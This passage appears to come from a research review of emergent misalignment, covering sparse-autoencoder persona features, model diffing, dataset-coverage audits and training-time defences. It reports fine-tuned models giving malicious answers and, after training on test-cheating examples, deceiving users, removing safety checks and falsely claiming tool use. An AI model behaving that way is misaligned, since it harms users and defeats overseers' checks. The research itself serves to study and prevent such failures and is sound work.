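FAC's target set for a coding dataset would naturally consist of programming features, so a defender of FAC could say that the auditor chose the wrong features. A target set of features for personas, deception and refusals would be more relevant to the risk.

Even on this reply, coverage of the intended task reveals little about side effects, and the auditor has to know which side effects to look for. Wang and colleagues found their persona features by working backwards from models that were already misaligned. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation had increased most on the test prompts, steered the original model with each, and narrowed these down to the ten that best controlled misalignment. The ten include features for understatement in fiction and for scathing reviews, which few people would have thought to check in a coding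 dataset. An auditor can now check new data for these ten features, so the reply is stronger than it was before emergent misalignment was known, but only for this side effect.

Choosing features by their descriptions works to some extent. Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidates in each of four models, mostly for descriptions that suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or suppressed safety behaviour. In three of the models, they also tested random features from the same pool. For each feature, they found the highest misalignment rate that steering could produce while the model stayed coherent. This rate averaged 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected features and at most 0.2 percent for the random ones. But only about 20 percent of the selected candidates caused misalignment when used to steer an aligned model, so an auditor who flagged every suspicious description would still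 raise many false alarms.

A coverage list that includes the right feature also doesn't show whether fine-tuning will strengthen or weaken it. In OpenAI's misaligned models, the assistant persona feature fell more than any other, compared with the controls, and steering it back up brought the misalignment score below 1 percent in all of them. But good and bad advice both activate this feature before fine-tuning, so a coverage list would include it in either case.

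The reply would fail if someone chose a set of persona and safety features in advance, found that two datasets covered it equally, and then found that only one of them caused misalignment when used for fine-tuning. Matched sets of secure and insecure code are the obvious datasets to test.

### Secure and insecure code on the same requests

Two answers to a request for a script that writes to a log file might differ only in the file permissions they set. One sets them to `0o400`, which lets only the owner read the file, and the other to `0o777`, which lets anyone read, change or run it. Most of the features the two answers activate can also be the same. Minegishi and colleagues use these two settings, in otherwise different scripts, to show how their secure and insecure data differ.

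The table extends the example to two whole datasets with the same requests. The figures are invented.

| Feature | Highest activation, secure | Highest activation, insecure | Examples that activate it, secure | Examples that activate it, insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python syntax | 9.0 | 9.0 | 100% | 100% |
| File handling | 7.5 | 7.6 | 60% | 60% |
| File permissions | 6.1 | 6.3 | 15% | 18% |
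| Security vulnerabilities | 4.0 | 6.5 | 2% | 85% |
| Tax law | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold of zero, each dataset covers four of the five features, for a score of 0.8. The vulnerability feature counts for the secure dataset because a few of its scripts contain comments about preventing attacks. Raising the threshold to 5 would separate the datasets, but an auditor would have no reason to choose 5 without already knowing which dataset was harmful. The share of examples that activate each feature gives a clearer signal, but it shows only that one dataset is full of security flaws, and nothing in the table suggests that a model trained on it will praise dictators.

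Published measurements support parts of this picture. In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average activations for safe code from those for vulnerable code. In the deeper layers of the models they studied, the difference was less than 5 percent of the size of the overall activations. They were building a vulnerability detector and used other code datasets, so their result shows that the two kinds of code produce similar activations, but not that their feature coverage is equal.

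A second comparison used secure and insecure code from the original emergent misalignment study. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, added each dataset's average activations to those of an open model, Qwen3-14B, to forecast how often it would give unsafe answers after training. The forecasts were 45.05 percent for secure code and 44.85 percent for insecure code. The actual rates after training were 47.85 and 45.40 percent. Since the rate was slightly higher for secure code, the forecast did not miss a harmful effect specific to the insecure code in this test.

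The clearest measured case of datasets with probably similar coverage but different outcomes comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who kept the dataset size at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion that were flawed. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when 300 of the examples (5 percent) were insecure code, but became mildly misaligned when 4,500 (75 percent) were. The team did not compute coverage, but 300 insecure scripts would probably activate most of the features that 4,500 do. If so, binary coverage would be nearly the same for both datasets, even though only one misaligned the model.

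### Comparing the data with a control

If presence alone cannot separate the two code datasets, a defender may propose measuring how they differ. Minegishi and colleagues did this by labelling insecure examples 1 and secure examples 0, then selecting the 100 features whose activation correlated most strongly with the label. They then measured the cosine similarity between these features' directions and those of toxic features, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2 2B, the average was 0.209 for the insecure features and 0.047 for features selected the same way for secure code. The insecure features were closer to the toxic ones in all five models tested.

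This is the best of the three replies, but it no longer uses coverage as Li and colleagues define it. The comparison depends on how strongly features respond, and it needs a second dataset. An auditor rarely has a corrected copy of a real dataset, though the original model's answers to the same requests might serve as a substitute.

The measurement also calls for caution. Before reading the activations, Minegishi and colleagues added a line asking the model to classify the content as secure or insecure, so the selected features may partly reflect how the model classified the code. They describe their evidence as mainly correlational. Similarity also fails to rank models from different families by how many misaligned answers they give. Llama-3.1 8B had the highest similarity, 0.303, and gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss 20B had a similarity of 0.168 and gave 81.

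Weight changes can be compared as well as activations. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines whether training on insecure-code examples would change the weights in the same direction as training on harmful answers on other subjects. This is closer to what training does than comparing activations, because it takes account of the answer the model has to learn.

However, a measure of the data alone cannot account for differences caused by the training method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With a rank-32 adapter the misalignment rate was 3.4 percent, pooled over four runs, and with full fine-tuning it was 0.3 percent. Because the data were identical, every coverage score and every comparison with a control would be too. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used full fine-tuning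 in their code experiment, which may be why insecure code did no more harm there than secure code.

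## The internal features that broadly misaligned models share

If a shared feature carries the effects of narrow fine-tuning to other topics, a model trained on bad car advice and one trained on bad legal advice should change internally in much the same way. Blocking that change should also prevent the broad misalignment. Experiments support both predictions for datasets of bad advice. The evidence for insecure code is more mixed, and no single feature accounts for all the changes.

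### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for shared features by model diffing, comparing the internal features of two models, in this case GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Their SAE had 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. They trained it on GPT-4o's base model, the pretrained version that has not yet learned to chat. The SAE's features therefore describe directions that existed before anyone fine-tuned the model on bad advice.

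In full, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same 44 test prompts and average each feature's activation over all tokens, leaving out the system message (the developer's standing instructions).
2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's to get each feature's activation shift. Rank the features by this shift and keep the 1,000 with the largest increases.
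3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at one fixed strength. For the 40 that cause the most misalignment, try 15 strengths and use the highest that leaves at most 10 percent of answers incoherent. Steer the misaligned models in the opposite direction under the same limit. Keep the ten features that control misalignment best.
4. Work out what each of the ten represents by reading the web pages and chats that activate it most, and by checking which vocabulary tokens lie closest to its direction.

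The first two steps show only that a feature changed along with the behaviour, while the third tests whether it can cause the behaviour. To rank the features across all the datasets, the team averaged their shifts over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code. A feature's number is its place in this ranking. The team found that a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features, so the ranking does not depend much on the choice of flawed dataset.

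The same 44 prompts served both to find the features and to measure misalignment, so the features might work less well on other prompts.

### The toxic persona feature

The feature with the strongest effect was #10, which OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the "toxic persona". On web text, it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a transcript of German airmen laughing about their wartime attacks and a fictional man's boast about his system for seducing women. The tokens closest to its direction include "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

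In chats, #10 activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character with no rules, while others use a different excuse, such as historical research. Wang and colleagues tested whether the feature's peak activation could distinguish role-playing jailbreaks from other prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 against ordinary instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. The second score supports the feature's name better, because the other jailbreaks also seek forbidden content but don't ask the model to play a character.

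Steering GPT-4o towards feature #10 raised its misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, and the answers read like those of a comically evil character. When asked to design a religion, for example, the steered model proposed one based on controlling people. The next three features also represent a manner of speaking. Steering towards sarcastic advice (#89) raised the score to 43 percent, towards sarcasm and satire (#31) to 38 percent, and towards sarcasm in fiction (#55) to 23 percent. The weakest of the ten features raised it to only 6 percent.

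Subtracting feature #10 from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information. This may be partly because the insecure-code model was less misaligned to begin with. Its misalignment score was 20 percent, compared with 56 to 71 percent for eight models trained on incorrect advice about maths, science, health and cars. Steering is also a crude substitute for fine-tuning, because at strengths high enough to cause misalignment, some of the answers were incoherent or stopped abruptly.

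In the main comparison, which covered code and eight kinds of advice, the shift in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This is the best evidence that the datasets share the feature. Training on correct answers in the same domains produced smaller shifts and no broad misalignment.

Ranking features by activation shift may still overlook important causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimated each feature's contribution to particular answers. They used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and 35 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned, to the same prompts. For feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, the estimate is

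$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction, $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the activation vector at that token, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is the average activation vector over many prompts, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the activations. The first product, including its minus sign, measures how much the direction could raise the answer's probability. The second measures how far the activations lie along that direction. A feature gets a high value only if it is both influential and active. The researchers then subtracted the value for the aligned answer from the value for the misaligned one.

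Among the 100 features with the largest differences, more could change misalignment when steered than among the 100 with the largest activation shifts. The strongest was a "provocative" feature, which responds to heated political writing. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent. It was also the strongest feature for making a model endorse a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, so a feature that misaligned models share may not be specific to misalignment.

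### The same comparison in open models

Two researchers repeated much of the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. They recorded activations just before each reply began and looked for the SAE features whose directions best matched the change caused by fine-tuning. In Llama, these included features for prompts that ask the model to play an evil character and for psychological manipulation. In Qwen, they included features for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. Switching off ten such features in one layer considerably reduced misalignment in each model but did not eliminate it.

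In the replication, many of the same features also rose in models trained on good medical advice, though by less. Fine-tuning of any kind may weaken whatever normally suppresses these features in a chat model. A rise in a villain feature therefore means little without a matched control. Still, the steering tests by Vetter and colleagues showed that such features can cause misalignment in open models.

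### Directions computed without a sparse autoencoder

Researchers can find a misalignment direction without an SAE by taking a model's average activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. Anna Soligo and colleagues did this for models trained on different flawed datasets. Li and colleagues report, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, that the resulting directions had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Soligo's team could make an aligned model misaligned by adding such a direction, and could reduce misalignment in many other models by removing it.

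The similarity extends to the parts of the model that produce the direction. Haseeb and Tahir studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. For each model, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations towards the misalignment direction. Of 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the expected overlap would be $5^3/368^2$, or about 0.001 heads.

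The researchers then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The table shows misalignment rates for 144 answers per condition, with a coherence threshold of 70. The last column gives the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
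| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The 144 answers came from only nine prompts, and the medical model wrote all the sample answers that Haseeb and Tahir used to compute the directions. Even so, when they replaced a model's three common heads with those from another model, the replacements had on average 59 to 119 percent of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

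All three of these datasets contain advice, and the agreement largely disappeared when Li and colleagues extended the comparison to code. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. The effect of removing a direction also depended on which dataset it came from. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48 percent, which fell to 1.30 percent when the team removed that model's own direction but rose to 15.28 percent when they removed the direction from the insecure-code model.

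The similarity between two datasets' directions seems to depend more on format than on subject. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the direction from medical advice had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular aesthetic tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Rewriting the aesthetic answers as short programs with the same content lowered the similarity to −0.12. Converting advice to code and code to advice also reduced misalignment rates by 52.5 percent on average.

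A low similarity doesn't rule out a shared feature, however. A direction computed from averages combines everything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones, including their style and subject. Suppose two directions are $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{b}$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a common persona component and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are specific to each dataset. If the three are perpendicular and $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are each three times as long as $\mathbf{p}$, the cosine similarity is

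$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2 + 9\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert^2} = 0.1$$

Nadaf tried to isolate the persona component by keeping the text constant. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had not been fine-tuned on flawed data, processed each answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf took the four main directions of difference between the two prompts in each of four domains, including code. The average overlap between domains was 51 percent, whereas random directions would overlap by less than 0.1 percent. The directions shared by all the domains captured 89 percent of those for code. The model therefore represents a reckless programmer much as it represents a reckless adviser. The experiment doesn't show how far training on insecure code moves the model along this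 direction, and the near-zero similarity in Olmo suggests that other changes can outweigh that movement.

### Features that weaken

The search for persona features covered only features whose activation rose. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most and tested whether restoring each one would make misaligned models behave normally. Of the ten most effective at this, several were features for answering questions or giving advice, and one was for expressions of grief and remorse.

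Restoring the assistant persona feature reduced misalignment the most, almost eliminating it. It also kept incoherent answers below 1 percent, while restoring any of the other features increased incoherence. GPT-5 described answers steered towards the assistant persona as clear, neutral and practical, and answers steered away from it as whimsical and abstract.

Restoring these assistant features could realign a misaligned model, but for many of them, suppressing the feature in the original GPT-4o did little to misalign it. By contrast, activating the toxic persona feature misaligns the original model, and suppressing it realigns a misaligned one. OpenAI concludes that persona features drive misalignment, while assistant features protect against it. This would explain why losing one assistant feature is not enough to misalign a normal model.

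Coverage cannot measure this loss, because good and bad advice both activate the assistant feature before fine-tuning. Suppose the feature's average activation is 2.0 on both datasets, and that it stays at 2.0 after training on the good advice but falls to 0.5 after training on the bad advice. SAE activations are never negative, so the score has no value that would indicate a decrease. Weighting the score by how often or how strongly the feature fires would not help, because the original model produces the same activations for both datasets. The decrease appears only in the activations of the fine-tuned model, which does not exist when an auditor computes the score. An auditor who assumed that training strengthens strongly active features would wrongly predict that the bad advice would strengthen this one.

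### Holding features in place during training

Steering shows what a feature can do when someone changes it artificially. A more direct test of its role in fine-tuning is to stop it from changing and see whether misalignment still develops. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the model before and after training on incorrect financial advice and used steering to select 20 features. Some of these rise during misaligning training ($K^+$) and others may fall ($K^-$). They then fine-tuned the original model again with an additional penalty:

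$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2\right]$$

Here $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the copy and 1.5 in the trained model, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If its activation in the trained model is 0.8 instead, it adds nothing. The full loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{block}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the constraint.

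Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice produced a misalignment rate of 40 percent. The rate fell to 21 percent with $\lambda = 10^3$ and to 2.8 percent with $\lambda = 10^5$, but at the higher setting 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result by also freezing the layers after the constrained one, which reduced misalignment from 38 to 3 percent and left incoherence near its normal level. They measured all these rates on prompts they had not used to select the features, so the weakness in the GPT-4o procedure doesn't apply.

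The most important result for the shared-feature account came from constraining the same 20 finance features while training on other subjects, including health, law, careers and vulnerable code. Across six domains, the constraint reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' success at their training task, which was to give bad answers, fell by 4.14 percent in relative terms. A model trained on incorrect legal advice thus still gave incorrect legal advice, but rarely behaved maliciously elsewhere.

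Constraining random features, or features chosen by activation shift alone, reduced misalignment only partly at best, so both the choice of features and testing them by steering matter. Constraining the steering-tested features also separated the narrow behaviour from its wider effects more cleanly than Nadaf's method of removing persona directions entirely during training, which prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

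When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Changes to later layers were not needed for this, since misalignment returned even with those layers frozen. Replacing the constrained layer's activations with the original model's at each token of the answer removed the misalignment again, so the cause lay in that layer or an earlier one. A new search of the layer found other features that could produce misalignment, and constraining both sets kept the rate consistently lower. Training thus seems to produce misalignment through the original 20 features first, but it can also do so through others in the same layer. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty pushing it towards those other features, so they may matter less in practice than in this experiment.

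### Missing features and differences between datasets

An SAE can only reveal features in its dictionary, which depends on its training text. In the open-model replication, SAEs trained on pretraining text alone revealed far fewer misalignment-related features in Llama than SAEs whose training included chats. OpenAI trained its SAE on pretraining text alone, so its list of ten features is probably incomplete.

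The persona explanation has some support that doesn't depend on an SAE. Nadaf's directions came directly from the activations. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and read the reasoning it wrote before replying. The model sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or as "AntiGPT", and mentioned such characters much more often than models rewarded for correct answers did.

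Misaligned models also differ from one another, which is a harder problem for the account. Obviously incorrect advice tends to activate the sarcasm features, while subtly incorrect advice tends to activate an understatement feature. The models' behaviour varies too. The table uses scores from Wang and colleagues to compare GPT-4o steered towards single features with versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on flawed data. Each score is the percentage of answers that show the behaviour.

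| Version of GPT-4o | Overall misalignment | Illegal recommendations | Factual errors | Wrong ranking of CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered: toxic persona (#10) | 57 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered: sarcasm and satire (#31) | 38 | 43 | 22 | 20 |
| Steered: scathing review (#269) | 6 | 10 | 4 | 77 |
| Fine-tuned: obviously wrong maths | 61 | 95 | 89 | 67 |
| Fine-tuned: obviously wrong health advice | 60 | 96 | 84 | 0 |
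| Fine-tuned: insecure code | 20 | 14 | 12 | 0 |

Steering towards the toxic persona reproduces almost all of the overall misalignment of the models trained on bad advice, but it reproduces none of their factual errors. The maths and health models have nearly the same overall score, yet only the maths model ranks CVs wrongly. An auditor who checked only the toxic persona could not anticipate that difference.

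Fine-tuned models also differ from models that are only instructed to be evil. Li and colleagues compared four open models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models given an evil system prompt. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and malice averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models but only −0.08 in the prompted ones. If fine-tuning only switched on a general evil persona, the two correlations should be more similar.

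Some unwanted behaviour involves the toxic persona less, or not at all. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, its misalignment score stayed at zero, but it became more willing to deceive users and remove safety checks. The toxic persona's activation rose less than in the broadly misaligned models. Steering towards the toxic persona increased the removal of safety checks but not false claims to have used a tool. Steering towards a separate "deception" feature did increase those claims. In models fine-tuned on human-written data, including real code with vulnerabilities, the toxic persona was barely active. Some of those models still gave misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Training on harmless human-written data had a similar effect.

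## Why narrow training strengthens a shared feature

Model diffing can show that training GPT-4o on bad car advice strengthens its toxic persona feature, but not why car advice would strengthen a feature for villains. There are two main explanations, one based on the geometry of features and the other on the training process. Minegishi and colleagues propose that the features strengthened by flawed data lie close to harmful features in the model's activation space, so training that strengthens one also strengthens the other. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that misbehaving everywhere is easier to learn than misbehaving on one topic, and that it fits the training data better.

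A forecaster would measure different things depending on which explanation is right. If the explanation is geometry, the forecaster would measure the angles between features, which can be computed with an SAE before fine-tuning. If it is ease of learning, the forecaster would compare how well a narrow and a broad solution fit the data, as Soligo's team did by training both. Domingues and colleagues describe the question as contested, partly because the studies use such different models, data and training methods that their explanations can't be tested against one another.

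### Superposition

A space with $d$ dimensions can fit at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so under superposition some of a model's feature directions must overlap. When one feature is active, others in nearby directions appear slightly active too, but the model can usually tolerate this interference because few features are active at once.

Minegishi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has to pass its input through two neurons and then rebuild it. The network fits six features into the two neurons by pointing them in different directions around a circle. With even spacing, neighbours would be 60 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Which features become neighbours depends on the data. Two features that are often active together end up with similar directions, because if they pointed in opposite directions they would cancel out whenever both were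 on. Features that never occur together can point in opposite directions because they are never on at the same time to cancel out.

By the same logic, a language model would place two concepts close together if they often appear together in its pretraining text. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that this happens with insecure code and toxic language, because people discuss careless file permissions in informal forums where the language is often heated. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it on pretraining text.

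### The spillover formula

Write the activations at one token as a weighted sum of feature directions, $\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$, where each $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length 1. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the activations along the direction of an insecure-code feature:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h} \approx \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{target}}$$

The activation of any other feature $j$ is roughly the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{d}_j$, so it changes by

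$$\Delta f_j = \langle \mathbf{d}_j, \Delta\mathbf{h}\rangle \approx \alpha\,\langle \mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{d}_{\text{target}}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine similarity for directions of length 1. Minegishi and colleagues call this effect gradient spillover. In Gemma-2 2B, the average similarity to toxic features is 0.209 for insecure code and 0.047 for secure code. At these averages, raising an insecure-code feature by 10 would raise a toxic feature by about 2.1, while the same increase in a secure-code feature would raise it by about 0.5. This can happen even if the toxic feature is never active in the training data.

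The derivation assumes that every concept is a straight direction, although models represent some concepts, such as dates, in a circular arrangement. It also assumes that an SAE detects a feature with the same direction that it uses to rebuild the activations, but the SAEs for the Gemma models learn these two directions separately. These SAEs also set any feature below a threshold to zero, so a toxic feature could rise by 2.1 and still appear inactive.

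A larger assumption is that training strengthens the insecure-code feature at all, and that it does so by pushing directly on the activations. Fine-tuning actually changes the weights, which then alter the activations by different amounts on different prompts. Because the constant $\alpha$ can take any value, the formula gives the relative changes among features but not the size of the push or which prompts receive it. Li and colleagues found that prompts closer to the training data draw more malicious answers, which fills part of this gap.

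The formula also describes a single small step, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that a long series of steps can behave differently. Many defences try to keep fine-tuning updates perpendicular to the directions in weight space that matter for safety. Early updates may avoid these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends later updates towards them. Under the paper's conditions, the damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do 16 times the damage. If something similar holds for activations, a similarity of zero before training would be weak evidence that narrow training will have no broad effects.

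### Tests on five models and four domains

To test this account, Minegishi and colleagues averaged the best matches between two groups of 100 features, so their similarity scores are higher than the typical similarity between the groups. Even random directions would give a positive score. Gemma-2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the closest of 100 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.05. The score for secure code is therefore about what chance would produce, and the score for insecure code is four times as high.

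The table gives the results for all five models. The last two columns count misaligned answers to the same eight questions, and none of the models gave any before fine-tuning.

| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code | Misaligned answers, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
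| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure code had the higher similarity and led to more misaligned answers. Similarity less clearly explains how much misalignment it caused in each model. Within the Gemma family, larger models have lower similarity and give fewer misaligned answers, and Minegishi and colleagues describe the two as strongly correlated. Across all five models, however, the correlation is only 0.03, because Llama and gpt-oss don't fit the pattern.

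Even the trend within the Gemma family is less clear than it looks. Training on secure code also produced misaligned answers in the smaller models. Subtracting those leaves 41 for the 2B model, 47 for the 9B model and 6 for the 27B model, so the model with the highest similarity no longer has the largest effect. Training on bad advice reverses the order of the two smaller models. After incorrect health advice, the 9B model gave 546 misaligned answers and the 2B model gave 297. The 9B model also gave more after training on career and legal advice.

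The measure is better at comparing datasets for a single model, which is what an auditor usually needs to do. In Gemma-2 2B, the similarity to toxic features was 0.209 for insecure code (97 misaligned answers), 0.254 for incorrect health advice (297), 0.270 for incorrect career advice (419) and 0.280 for incorrect legal advice (347). Ranking the datasets by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by misaligned answers, except for the last two. Correct advice in the same three domains scored about 0.05 and led to between 30 and 41 misaligned answers. Four flawed datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is encouraging.

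It is less certain what the similarity score measures. A feature on both lists would have a similarity of 1 with itself, and Minegishi and colleagues don't mention removing duplicates. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code features were also among the toxic features, and the other 83 matched no better than secure-code features do, the average would be 0.209. Duplicates would still be evidence that insecure code and toxic text share something, but each would be a single feature used for both, so no spillover between neighbouring features would be needed. A coverage list could in principle include such a feature, because it would be active on the training data.

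The team selected the toxic features using text with high and low toxicity ratings, and the words these features promote most are swear words. But most of the misaligned answers from Gemma-2 2B are not profane. They include a proposal to abolish taxes and found a cult, and a claim that women should keep to domestic roles. Closeness to features for swearing may therefore be only a rough proxy for closeness to whatever produces these answers.

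Minegishi and colleagues also found that, during training, Gemma-2 2B's activations on the test questions moved towards the insecure-code and toxic features, mostly in the early steps, while their similarity to secure-code features stayed flat or fell. Misaligned answers became more common over the same period. Spillover predicts this, but so does any other explanation in which flawed data strengthen a harmful feature.

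The difference between flawed and correct data in similarity to harmful features was largest in the early layers. Soligo reports that steering a 48-layer model towards misalignment worked best in layers 20 to 28, and that single-layer adapters were also most effective there. The two teams studied different models, but if both patterns hold in the same model, harmful features are closest to the flawed data in layers where steering has less effect.

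### Removing the examples closest to toxic features

Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to filter training data. For each example in a mixture of secure and insecure code, they measured how close Gemma-2 2B's activations were to toxic feature directions, then removed the closest half. Because the filter compares raw activations with these directions, it can flag an example even if every toxic feature has zero activation in the SAE.

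The table compares this filter with removing half of the examples at random and with removing those that a language model judged most dangerous. Perplexity measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts insecure code, so a lower figure means the model learned more of the task.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
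| Examples flagged by a language model removed | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half closest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

The geometric filter cut misaligned answers by 34.5 percent, to almost the same number that the model gave after training on secure code alone. The filter seems to have removed the more harmful examples while leaving much of the insecure code in place. The model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code slightly better, as measured by perplexity, than the model trained on a random half, which would be very unlikely if the filter had removed most of the insecure examples.

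The geometric filter's lead of two answers over the language-model judge is too small to be meaningful, and the judge's instructions were poorly suited to the task. They listed violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning as the dangerous categories, and told the judge to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written. The geometric filter had a larger effect in Gemma-2 9B, where it reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, while random removal reduced them to 53.

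These results are evidence that closeness to toxic features helps identify harmful examples, but they do not show that closeness causes the harm. Minegishi and colleagues note that testing this would require changing how close the features are and checking whether misalignment changes too, which they have not done.

### Training a model to misbehave on one topic only

A model trained on bad medical advice also changes its behavior in other areas, even though learning only to give bad medical advice would satisfy the training data. Soligo and Turner set out to force a model to learn this narrow solution so they could compare it with the broad one. They describe the experiment most fully in an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

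After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, the model gave bad advice in about 60 percent of its answers to medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment disappeared only when that share fell to a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

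What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. GPT-4o rewrote each medical example as one about another subject, such as finance, with a structure as similar as possible. Training then minimised

$$L_{\text{medical}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{KL}}^{\text{other}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the original model $\theta_0$ on the rewritten examples, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So a narrow solution exists, and it gives bad medical advice about as often as the broad one.

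The penalty's effect depends on the text used to compute it. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) computed a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data. It prevented broad misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow misbehaviour and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required the model to depart from its usual behaviour. By contrast, the penalty in Soligo and Turner's experiment left the model free to change on medical questions.

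With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the broad solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show in their answers. For the comparisons that follow, the researchers used models that stayed narrow under this test.

### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and Turner trained narrow and broad versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, all acting on layer 24 of the 48-layer model. They then compared the narrow and broad versions on efficiency and stability.

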